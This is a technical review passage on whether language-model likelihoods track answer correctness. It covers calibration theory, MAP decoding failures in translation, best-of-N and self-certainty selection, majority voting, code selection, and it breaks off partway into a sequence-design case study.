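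| Model | Answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain-of-thought (maths only) | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain-of-thought (maths only) | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

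Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. This fits the theory, since a weak model can still accurately estimate how often it is wrong. The instruction-tuned results fit too, because the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss and most of these models were trained further with other objectives. In one set of three related models, the base model and its SFT version were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

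Base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K. The most common final answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a small share of the 50 samples because the reasoning went wrong in many different ways. This calibration error need not harm a ranking.

To test the condition itself, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on modules to predict a base model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the module predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The evidence is modest because it covers only 15 combinations from one model family and one dataset, but it supports the proposed explanation more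 directly than the main results do.

These results concern differences between questions, since each question contributes only one confidence and one top answer. They support using semantic confidence to decide which answers to trust, but they give weaker support for picking the most probable answer to a single question. If the top class has a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, no rule that always picks some other class can be right more than 30% of the time on those questions. If instead the top class has a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.35, calibration requires only that the top class be right 40% of the time, so the runner-up could be right the other 60%. Calibration of every class would rule this out, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it is too strong a property to expect in general.

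### Why the guarantee depends on the training distribution

The theory strictly covers only a model trained on the same distribution it is tested on. No model pretrains on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test distribution. The prompt format also has to be familiar. They expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

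The 70% example shows why coverage matters. Correcting the error lowers the loss by 0.023 per question of that kind. If such questions make up one in a million training examples, the correction lowers the overall loss by about 0.00000002, so training has almost no tendency to make it. For prompts absent from the training data, the correction doesn't lower the training loss at all.

A model can also be calibrated on a mixture of questions without being calibrated on each part. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common, and the model gives 70% confidence on both but is right 90% of the time on one kind and 50% on the other. It is perfectly calibrated over the mixture, but overconfident by 20 percentage points for someone who asks only the harder kind. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and conclude that a model can be calibrated on each part only if it can distinguish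 which part a question comes from. Their test sets are easy to tell apart, which may help explain why the base models were so well calibrated on all of them.

Another difficulty is that good calibration on single tokens does not guarantee good calibration over a long output. In training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models' average surprise (negative log-probability) at their own generations with their average surprise at human text. The two are equal for a model that matches human text. In practice, the surprise per token at the model's own text rises as the generation gets longer and its quality declines. Cao measured models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones accumulate this error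 at nearly the same rate as smaller ones.

### Fitting a reward

The second argument applies to training that uses explicit scores. Chen and colleagues ask what distribution a model should have over its outputs if better outputs deserve more probability but the model should keep exploring. They take the most spread-out distribution that reaches a given average reward, which has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, r(x,y)\bigr)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\bigl(\beta\, r(x,y')\bigr)$$

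Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high rewards. At β = 0 all outputs are equally probable, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best ones. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \beta\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

For a single prompt, Z(x) is constant, so the log-likelihood is a linear function of the reward with slope β. Two candidates' log-likelihoods therefore differ by β times the difference in their rewards. This is why Chen and colleagues expect a steep straight line from a perfectly calibrated model. Only the log-likelihood is linear, since each extra unit of reward multiplies the likelihood itself by e^β.

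A model that fitted this target exactly would rank the answers to each prompt perfectly. Its likelihoods could still be useless for comparing answers to different prompts, because Z(x) depends on how many outputs a prompt allows and how good they are. Suppose β = 2, and one prompt has one good answer (reward 1) and one bad answer (reward 0), while another prompt has 100 of each. The bad answer to the first prompt would then be more likely than any good answer to the second.

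| Prompt | Likelihood of each good answer | Likelihood of each bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good and 1 bad answer | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 100 good and 100 bad answers | 0.0088 | 0.0012 |

Within each prompt, a good answer is about 7.4 times as likely as a bad one. But the bad answer to the narrow prompt is more than 13 times as likely as any good answer to the open one. On a calibration curve, the prompts would form separate lines with the same slope. Subtracting each prompt's averages, which corrects for differences in difficulty, also removes log Z(x) and puts the prompts back on a single line.

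The ideal curve depends on the reward. Chen and colleagues reward a new sequence for its improvement over the sequence in the prompt, and give zero when there is no improvement. All candidates that fail to improve on the prompt should therefore be equally likely, however bad they are, so the ideal curve is flat for them. Without the cut-off at zero, the score of the prompt's sequence would be subtracted equally from every candidate's reward and would cancel against Z(x). The target distribution would then be the same whatever sequence the prompt contained, even though the model is meant to refine that sequence.

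Actual training objectives also differ from the pure exponential target. Chen and colleagues add a term that pulls the model towards a reference model, so the optimum lies between the exponential target and the reference model. The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar penalty for departing from the reference model. At its optimum, the log-likelihood is the reward times a constant, plus the log-likelihood under the reference model, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer with a modest reward can therefore outrank a better one if the reference model gave it a high enough probability. For a given prompt, the difference between the log-likelihoods under the trained and reference models is linear in the reward.

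### One meaning, several wordings

Even a perfectly calibrated model can give its highest likelihood to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with these probabilities:

| String | Probability | Meaning | Total for the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.3 | Paris | 0.6 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.2 | Paris | 0.6 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.1 | Paris | 0.6 |
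| "Rome" | 0.4 | Rome | 0.4 |

Calibrated probabilities for meanings do not imply a correct ordering of individual strings. A wrong answer such as "Rome" can be the most probable string even when the correct meaning has a total probability of 0.6, because that probability is split among several phrasings. If the model is right on 60% of the questions where its top meaning has a probability of 0.6, it is semantically calibrated, but ranking its strings by likelihood still puts "Rome" first.

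More samples make this worse. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but keeping the most likely string out of five gives "Rome" unless all five say Paris, so it is right only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A majority vote over the meanings of the same five samples is right 68% of the time. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to support the sharpening hypothesis, the idea that a model can improve its answers by concentrating on its most probable ones.

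Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem for multiple-choice questions, where the model scores a fixed list of answers. If "computer" is on the list, the model may have given part of its probability to "PC", an equally good answer that isn't listed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the loss as the total probability of all unlisted synonyms of the listed answers. If the options in the example are "Paris" and "Rome", the loss is 0.3, and it lowers only the score for "Paris".

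According to the same work, the loss cannot change the model's choice if the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Here they have 0.3 and the gap is 0.1, so the loss could have changed the choice. If "Paris" had 0.55, "Rome" 0.3 and everything else 0.15, the gap would be 0.25, and no way of dividing the 0.15 among synonyms could reverse the order. Splitting is therefore a minor problem for short answers with one standard form, but a much more serious one for explanations, proofs and programs, which people can write in an enormous number of ways.

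### When the most probable output is a bad one

Years before chat assistants became common, machine translation researchers found that a model's most probable output can be poor. Their systems normally used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends each by a token. A larger beam usually finds more probable translations, but they aren't always better. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows translation quality peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as the translations become too short.

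*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds the model's most probable translation. Because adding a token never raises a sequence's probability, the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

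| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (likeliest token at each step) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search gave good results only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Other systems also had this problem, with empty translations for 47.7% of sentences in an older type of network and 25.8% in a larger and stronger one. The share was close to 100% for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

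Normalising by length removed the empty outputs but did not fully fix the ranking. The search finished in time on roughly half of the sentences. On those, the translation with the highest length-normalised likelihood scored 36.4 on average, slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search scored without normalisation. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, the best result. Likelihood was therefore a decent guide to quality among translations of the right length, and most of the loss in quality came from comparing translations of different lengths.

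*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can give a bad output the highest probability. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples are bad, split evenly among 10 bad outputs. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a good translation is most probable as long as ε is below 1/3. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and the same number of bad outputs, a good abstract is most probable only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would almost never generate a bad abstract when sampled, but its most probable output would still be bad.

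This explains why long inputs cause more trouble. In translation, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty output falls as the input gets longer, but the probability of any particular good translation falls much faster. They also used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions under the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model from Meta. That response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer.

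Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of otherwise perfect 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A model trained on them would produce about ten errors per story, and only around one sample in 38,000 would have none. But the most probable story would have no errors, because the correct spelling of every word is more likely than any misspelling. Likelihood gives a low rank to mistakes that take a different form each time, since each has little probability, but not to mistakes that recur in the same form, such as stopping immediately or copying the prompt.

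Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that a translation model's most probable translations hold so little of the total probability that which one ranks first is close to arbitrary. Random samples from the model, however, match the statistics of human translations fairly well. They conclude that the model's distribution as a whole is informative, and that it is a mistake to judge it by its single most probable output.

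Outputs with the highest likelihoods can be poor too. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations of short text passages, generated by the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. In one example, a continuation of a sports report is reasonable at a log-likelihood of −74, while another at −14 mostly repeats the prompt word for word. Each point on their curve averages only five sentences, and the curve pools different prompts, so the turning point is approximate and need not apply to individual prompts.

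Zhang and colleagues also found that fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point. A user who takes one sample will hardly ever see such an output, but best-of-N by likelihood picks one whenever it is among the candidates. If 0.5% of samples lie in that region, the chance of selecting one is about 5% with 10 candidates, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding everything beyond the turning point and favouring the likelier outputs among the rest, but the results were still worse than those of standard methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time.

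## How well likelihood selects answers in question answering, mathematics and code

On most standard benchmarks, likelihood is a fair guide to which questions a model has answered correctly, but a much weaker guide to which of several answers to one question is correct. Zenn and Geiping tested both uses on 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 (in four sizes), Qwen2.5, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and Olmo 3. A post-trained model is one that has also gone through the later training stages. The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (formatting instructions).

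They generated answers with eight decoding methods, which are rules for turning a model's token probabilities into text. Four work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling favours more likely tokens, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and ε-sampling drops every token below a fixed probability. The other four favour outputs that are likely as a whole: beam search, best-of-N by likelihood, and two approximations to power sampling, which draws a whole output with probability proportional to p(y | x)^α for some α above 1.

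Zenn and Geiping ran the Qwen3 models without their long "thinking" phase because answers could have at most 3,072 tokens. With thinking on, the models often hit that limit before answering. The results may not carry over to models that reason at length or to much larger models.

### Telling easy questions from hard ones

For post-trained models, likelihood and correctness were positively correlated across the prompts of nearly every benchmark, most strongly on MATH500. The correlations for base models were just as clear on MATH500 but varied more across benchmarks. On IFEval, they were negative, often strongly, while those for post-trained models were small and positive. Apart from beam search, the decoding method made little difference, as did dividing the log-likelihood by length.

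Post-trained models did better here, although Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be better calibrated. Both findings can hold because Zenn and Geiping tested only whether raw sequence likelihoods put answers in the right order, and post-training can improve that order while distorting the scale of the likelihoods.

Likelihood also tracked correctness more closely where the model was more accurate. Zenn and Geiping plotted accuracy against the strength of the likelihood–correctness correlation for every combination of model, benchmark and method, and the two rose together (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). The points cluster by benchmark, so there are fewer independent observations than points, and some of the trend may come from other differences between the benchmarks. Still, the pattern is a problem for using likelihood to flag wrong answers, because likelihood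 is least reliable on the tasks where the model fails most.

### Why this does not help with decoding

If likelier answers are right more often across a benchmark, it is tempting to conclude that a decoding method that finds likelier answers will be more accurate. Power sampling shows why this doesn't follow. Let f(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that its average is the accuracy on the prompt. Under power sampling this average is $\sum_y f(y)\,p(y \mid x)^\alpha / \sum_y p(y \mid x)^\alpha$, and differentiating with respect to α gives

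$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\bigl(f(y),\, \log p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The covariance is taken over answers to a single prompt. It equals q(1 − q)d, where q is the share of correct answers and d is the average log-likelihood of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. With q = 0.5, raising α by 0.1 raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points if d = 2 and lowers it by the same amount if d = −2. Differences in likelihood between prompts do not enter the formula, so a strong correlation between likelihood and correctness across a benchmark does not show whether favouring likelier outputs would raise or lower accuracy.

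Zenn and Geiping compared decoding methods, using low-temperature sampling (τ = 0.25) as the baseline and giving every other method its best setting, chosen with knowledge of the right answers. Even with that advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline across benchmarks. Power sampling found more likely outputs, but they were not always more accurate. The token-by-token methods often produced outputs that were less likely but more accurate. Tuning the settings within one method was no more reliable.

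Beam search unexpectedly produced outputs that were usually both less likely and less accurate than the baseline's. The software that Zenn and Geiping used divides scores by length when it compares partial outputs, and the search ended up with very long outputs, whose total likelihood is low.

### Choosing among answers to one question

Zenn and Geiping measured within-prompt ranking directly. They drew 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness separately for each prompt. The average correlation was clearly positive only on MATH500. On the other benchmarks, the correlations spread about equally on both sides of zero.

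Some of that spread is noise, since with 32 answers and no real relationship, chance alone gives rank correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Some prompts may well have a real positive correlation and others a negative one, but a user who doesn't know the right answers can't directly tell which are which.

Prompts with more correct answers among their 32 tended to have more positive correlations, although the spread around this trend was large. A plausible explanation is that likelihood tracks what the model typically says. When the model usually gets a question right, its mistakes are unusual and have lower likelihoods, but when it usually gets the question wrong, the correct answer is the unusual one. If so, selecting by likelihood would help to remove occasional mistakes but not those the model usually makes.

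### The sharpening hypothesis

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable picture in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where they develop the sharpening hypothesis. They start from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Finding a model's most probable output is a hard search problem (NP-hard in the worst case), but computing the likelihood of a given output is easy. A model's most likely answers may therefore contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reveals, and best-of-N by likelihood is a simple way to look for them.

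Huang, Block and colleagues prove how many samples this search needs. Let P be the total probability of all outputs whose likelihood is within a chosen factor of the maximum. Then best-of-N returns one of these with probability at least 1 − ρ as long as

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{P}$$

A 95% chance of success takes about 300 samples if P is 1%, and about 3 million if P is one in a million. The theorem is only about finding likely outputs, so whether those outputs are good has to be tested by experiment.

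They tested it on seven instruction-tuned models: four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were MATH, GSM8K's school-level problems, ProntoQA's true-or-false logic puzzles, and MMLU's college biology, physics and chemistry questions, with up to 256 questions per task. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood, without dividing by length.

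This beat a single sample at temperature 1 for every pair of model and task. The comparison with greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, was much closer. The changes in accuracy that Huang, Block and colleagues report are relative, so going from 50% to 55% counts as a gain of 10%:

| Change in accuracy against greedy decoding | Number of model–task pairs |
|---|---|
| Gain of more than 5% | 12 |
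| Gain of up to 5% | 12 |
| Loss of up to 5% | 11 |
| Loss of more than 5% | 7 |

The median change was a gain of 1.6%, and the changes ranged from a loss of 14.9% to a gain of 126.7%. A gain that large is possible only if greedy decoding was right less than 45% of the time. Many of the small changes in either direction may be noise, because for a model with 60% accuracy, a relative change of 5% is 3 percentage points, which is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 256 questions.

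Greedy decoding is hard to beat partly because it already searches for likely outputs, using little compute. If one output has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding will always find it, because at every step that output's next token must have a probability above one half, so no other token can be likelier. On such prompts, best-of-N by likelihood can at most return the same answer.

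Huang, Block and colleagues found two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. One was that the likelihood of a weak model, such as Llama-3.2-3B, was a poor signal of correctness. The other was answer length, since GPT-3.5's most likely answers on GSM8K tended to be short ones that skipped the reasoning and were wrong more often. Dividing the score by length generally gave larger gains than using the raw score, as did majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer.

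They also report that the 50 samples contained a correct answer for most questions, and take this as a sign that better scores could achieve much more. That inference is fair for MATH and GSM8K, but the result is weak evidence for the other four tasks, because random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce the right one within 50 attempts.

### Why both results can be true

In all of Huang, Block and colleagues' tests, choosing the most likely answer worked better than choosing one at random, but Zenn and Geiping found almost no relationship between likelihood and correctness among answers to the same prompt. The most important difference between the studies is probably the temperature used to sample the answers.

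How much selecting by likelihood helps can depend on the sampling temperature, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at temperature 1, 40% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 30% are wrong but plausible, and 30% are wrong because the model sampled an improbable token somewhere. Likelihood ranks this last group lowest but doesn't separate the other two. A random sample is then right 40% of the time, and the likeliest of many samples about 57% of the time (40 out of 70). At temperature 0.25, the model rarely samples such improbable tokens, so a random sample is already right about 57% of the time and choosing the likeliest gives no further improvement.

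Greedy decoding also avoids most improbable tokens, which would explain why selecting by likelihood has a large advantage over sampling at temperature 1 in every case, but only a modest and inconsistent advantage over greedy decoding. Someone who samples at temperature 1 and wants one good answer could get much of the benefit by lowering the temperature instead of generating 50 candidates.

The choice of task also matters. Zenn and Geiping found positive correlations within prompts in mathematics, which makes up two of the six tasks in the other experiment. Huang, Block and colleagues also show that correct samples have higher log-likelihoods than wrong ones in four model–task pairs, but their plots pool different questions, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the gap.

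### Self-certainty

If the likelihood of the chosen tokens is a weak signal, the rest of the model's probabilities may hold a better one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V\, p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

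Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the vocabulary size, and p(j | x, y_{<i}) is the probability of token j at position i. The inner sum, divided by −V, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution. It is zero when all tokens are equally probable and grows as the distribution becomes more uneven.

Unlike likelihood, self-certainty at a given step does not depend on which token the sampler chose. If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the step's self-certainty is 0.51 whichever token the sampler picks. The log-probability is −0.22 for the likely token and −2.30 for either of the others. The choice affects self-certainty only by changing the distributions at later steps.

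The score is also sensitive to tokens with very low probability. If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, the most likely token is no more probable than before, but self-certainty doubles to 1.06. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are improbable at any step, so the score depends largely on how improbable they are.

Kang and colleagues compared the scores of 64 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each question in LiveBench-Math, a set of problems newer than the model. The average log-probability per token rose with answer length, while self-certainty hardly depended on it. The average can therefore favour long answers, whereas the raw sum favours short ones. On MATH, the average also tended to be high for responses with no usable answer, many of which were repetitive or rambling, while their self-certainty was low.

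As a selector, self-certainty was the only score that kept improving up to 64 candidates on LiveBench-Math. The others levelled off or got worse after 16. On the full MATH test set, however, it was clearly worse than a majority vote:

| Selection method on MATH | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
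| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |

Greedy decoding scored 48.0%. Majority voting also beat self-certainty on GSM8K, on LiveBench-Math and on a test of predicting a program's output. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, a model trained to reason at length scored 87.6% with a majority vote over 64 answers and 84.1% with self-certainty.

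The weighted vote in the table gives the candidate ranked r-th of N by self-certainty (N − r + 1)^p votes for its final answer. At p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and as p grows, the top-ranked candidate dominates. The table uses p = 1.2, which gained 0.7 percentage points over a plain vote with 64 candidates. At p = 2 the weighted vote fell to 60.0%, so the small gain depends on the choice of p.

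The method in the last row of the table ignores how often an answer occurs, so an answer that comes up once, in a high-confidence sample, can have a higher average than one that comes up 40 times. More candidates bring more one-off answers, and accuracy falls from 46.9% to 32.9%.

### Likelihood against the majority

Majority voting can be seen as a better way to estimate a final answer's likelihood. The answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability across all the ways of reaching it, like the semantic confidence of Nakkiran and colleagues, whereas sequence likelihood covers only one of those ways.

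Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability often gave lower accuracy than counting them equally, which fits their finding that likelihood and correctness are nearly unrelated within a prompt. Using raw likelihoods as weights also makes the votes extremely uneven. A sample with a log-likelihood of −30 counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as one at −35, so it can outvote a hundred of them. The rank-based weights of Kang and colleagues avoid this. With p = 1.2 and 64 candidates, the top candidate has only about twice the weight of one in the middle.

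Voting on answers from power sampling instead of low-temperature sampling mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 but lowered it on GPQA and MMLU. Power sampling also did well on MATH500 without a vote.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports a direct comparison on two tasks, GSM8K and Countdown, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning. In Countdown, the solver must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the comparison covers only problems with both right and wrong attempts.

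| Selection method | Countdown (3,483 problems) | GSM8K (472 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Model's own likelihood | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |

On GSM8K, likelihood was no better than random choice. With 472 problems, the 95% interval is about ±4 points, so the result is compatible with a small benefit from likelihood, but not one close to voting's. On Countdown, likelihood and voting tied, and both beat random choice by almost 20 points.

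Likelihood may work well on Countdown mainly because it favors short attempts, rather than because it measures correctness. Failed attempts tend to be long, because the model tries one combination after another, and long outputs have low likelihoods. Choosing the shortest attempt beat likelihood by 11 points. Voting is also at a disadvantage, since several different expressions can be correct and may split the vote.

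Majority voting has its own weakness, in that it often fails when most attempts are wrong. In the same experiment, it picked a right answer over 99% of the time on both tasks when most of the 32 attempts were right. When right attempts were in the minority, it succeeded on 38.8% of Countdown problems and 19.3% of GSM8K problems. Choosing at random would have succeeded on 21.7% of those GSM8K problems. An ideal score would find the correct minority. Likelihood seems poorly suited to this if it is also lowest for correct answers on the questions that a model usually gets wrong.

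### Programs

Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs almost never match as text. A common solution is to run the candidates on the same inputs and vote on their outputs. But if two programs must agree on every input to count as the same answer, a single unusual input can split a correct majority. *Semantic Voting* (2026) found that this kind of vote scored 19 to 52 percentage points below the best selector based on running the code.

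*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) gives programs partial credit when only some of their outputs agree, and selects the program whose outputs agree most with the other candidates' outputs. With 32 candidates from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method solved over 40% of the problems in a recent edition of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The model solved fewer without selection.

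Unlike methods that run the code, likelihood doesn't require suitable inputs or a safe place to run untrusted programs, but its results on code are mixed. The most favourable come from *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), which tests turning compiled machine code back into source code. From 100 candidates per input, the researchers kept the one with the lowest perplexity, equivalent to the highest length-normalised likelihood. This was the best method that did not run the code in three of four set-ups, where its success rates were 5.1, 8.0 and 5.7 percentage points above random choice, but it did no better than random choice in the fourth.

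On HumanEval, by contrast, Zenn and Geiping's correlations within prompts averaged near zero. The tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. In decompilation, the machine code determines almost everything the program has to do, so a wrong candidate often departs from text that the model can largely predict. Writing a program from a description requires choosing an approach, and a program that implements the wrong approach in a standard way can still be predictable from one token to the next.

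On LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues found that selecting answers by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code, and that the advantage grew with the number of candidates. For the Llama model, self-certainty still scored far below an oracle that always picks a correct program when there is one.

*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) points out that a fluent program can also be insecure. On four tasks, two of them in programming, the largest gains came from comparing the candidates and also removing any that failed a hard check, such as whether the code compiles.

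When the candidates come from several models, agreement among them can be misleading. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap", in which selection by consensus discards correct solutions to problems that only some of the models can solve. The researchers suspect that confidence scores helped avoid the trap, because a correct program can have a high likelihood even when no other candidate agrees with it.

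Among correct programs, likelihood may favour the worse ones. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested selection among programs that had already passed a correctness check, where the remaining goal was speed. Choosing the least likely program succeeded 80% of the time, against 50% for the most likely. The proposed explanation is that simple, slow code is far more common in training data than expert-optimised code, so a high likelihood indicates an ordinary solution. The method needs the correctness check because the least likely candidate overall would usually be gibberish.

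## A case study: designing sequences with a known score

Most tests in question answering, mathematics and code mark an answer right or wrong, so they can't measure how much better the most likely answers are than the rest. For their work on sequence design, Chen and colleagues used a formula as the oracle. It gives any sequence an exact score with almost no computation, which let them plot likelihood against regret. They published the curves first in *LLMs are Highly-Constrained Biophysical Sequence Optimizers* (2024) and then in its 2025 version.

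For two of the three training methods, reward fell as likelihood rose above about 0.7. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models become overconfident about sequences that go beyond their training data. The results fit that explanation, but the same pattern could also appear if the likeliest outputs were little more than copies of the input.

### Ehrlich functions

The formula belongs to a family that Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues named Ehrlich functions in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (2024). An Ehrlich function reproduces some of the difficulties of designing a protein without simulating one. It has two parts.

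One is a rule that certain symbols may never directly follow certain others. A sequence with even one forbidden pair is infeasible and scores −∞. Infeasible sequences stand for proteins that cells fail to produce and that therefore no assay can measure.

The other is a set of spaced motifs. A motif is a short list of symbols that must appear at fixed distances from one another, anywhere in the sequence. The function looks for the place where the most symbols of the motif match and takes the share that match. It then multiplies the shares of all c motifs:

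$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \prod_{i=1}^{c} h_q\bigl(x, m^{(i)}, s^{(i)}\bigr) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m^{(i)}$ lists the symbols of motif i, $s^{(i)}$ lists their distances from the motif's start, and $h_q$ is the largest share of the motif's symbols matched, rounded down to a multiple of 1/q. For motifs of four symbols, q = 4 gives credit for each matched symbol, while q = 1 gives credit only for a complete motif. The highest possible score is 1.

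The main test function of Chen and colleagues scores sequences of 32 symbols from a vocabulary of 32, with four motifs of four symbols and q = 4. There are about 10⁴⁸ such sequences. In one of their examples, the first motif is 3, 16, 15, 11, at distances 0, 2, 4 and 5. At the best position, the sequence has the 15 and the 11 in place but not the 3 or the 16, so the motif scores 1/2. Another motif also scores 1/2, and the other two each have one symbol in place and score 1/4. The sequence's score is the product, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, which gives a regret of 63/64, or about 0.98.

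If the missing 3 is allowed next to its new neighbours, putting it in place would raise the first motif to 3/4 and the total to 3/128, a gain of only 0.008. In a sequence with three complete motifs and a fourth at 3/4, a single correct change gains 0.25. The value of a change therefore depends on the rest of the sequence, as it does in proteins, where biologists call this epistasis.

Every Ehrlich function is constructed to have at least one perfect sequence. The motifs are consecutive pieces of a single feasible sequence, and any symbol may follow itself, so laying the motifs end to end and filling the gaps by repeating symbols gives a perfect sequence. For example, if the motifs are (0, 3) and (1, 2), each with its second symbol three places after the first, then 0 0 0 3 1 1 1 2 is a perfect sequence.

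To show that the functions resemble real problems, Chen and colleagues ran 64 versions of a genetic algorithm on two Ehrlich functions and on three sets of biological measurements. The versions that did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on the other, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.89. This result reasonably supports using the functions to compare search methods, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) has since used them for its own method. It is weaker support for conclusions about likelihood, because the two functions had sequences of only four and eight symbols and the comparison included no language model.

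### The LLOME loop

Chen and colleagues call their system LLOME, for Language Model Optimization with Margin Expectation. The prompt is a sequence, and the model must return a better one. The system works in rounds:

1. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines sequences and keeps the best, supplies 10,000 scored sequences to start from.
2. The system pairs each sequence with similar ones that have a higher score. The two members of a pair differ in at most a quarter of their positions.
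3. Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trains on these pairs for one pass.
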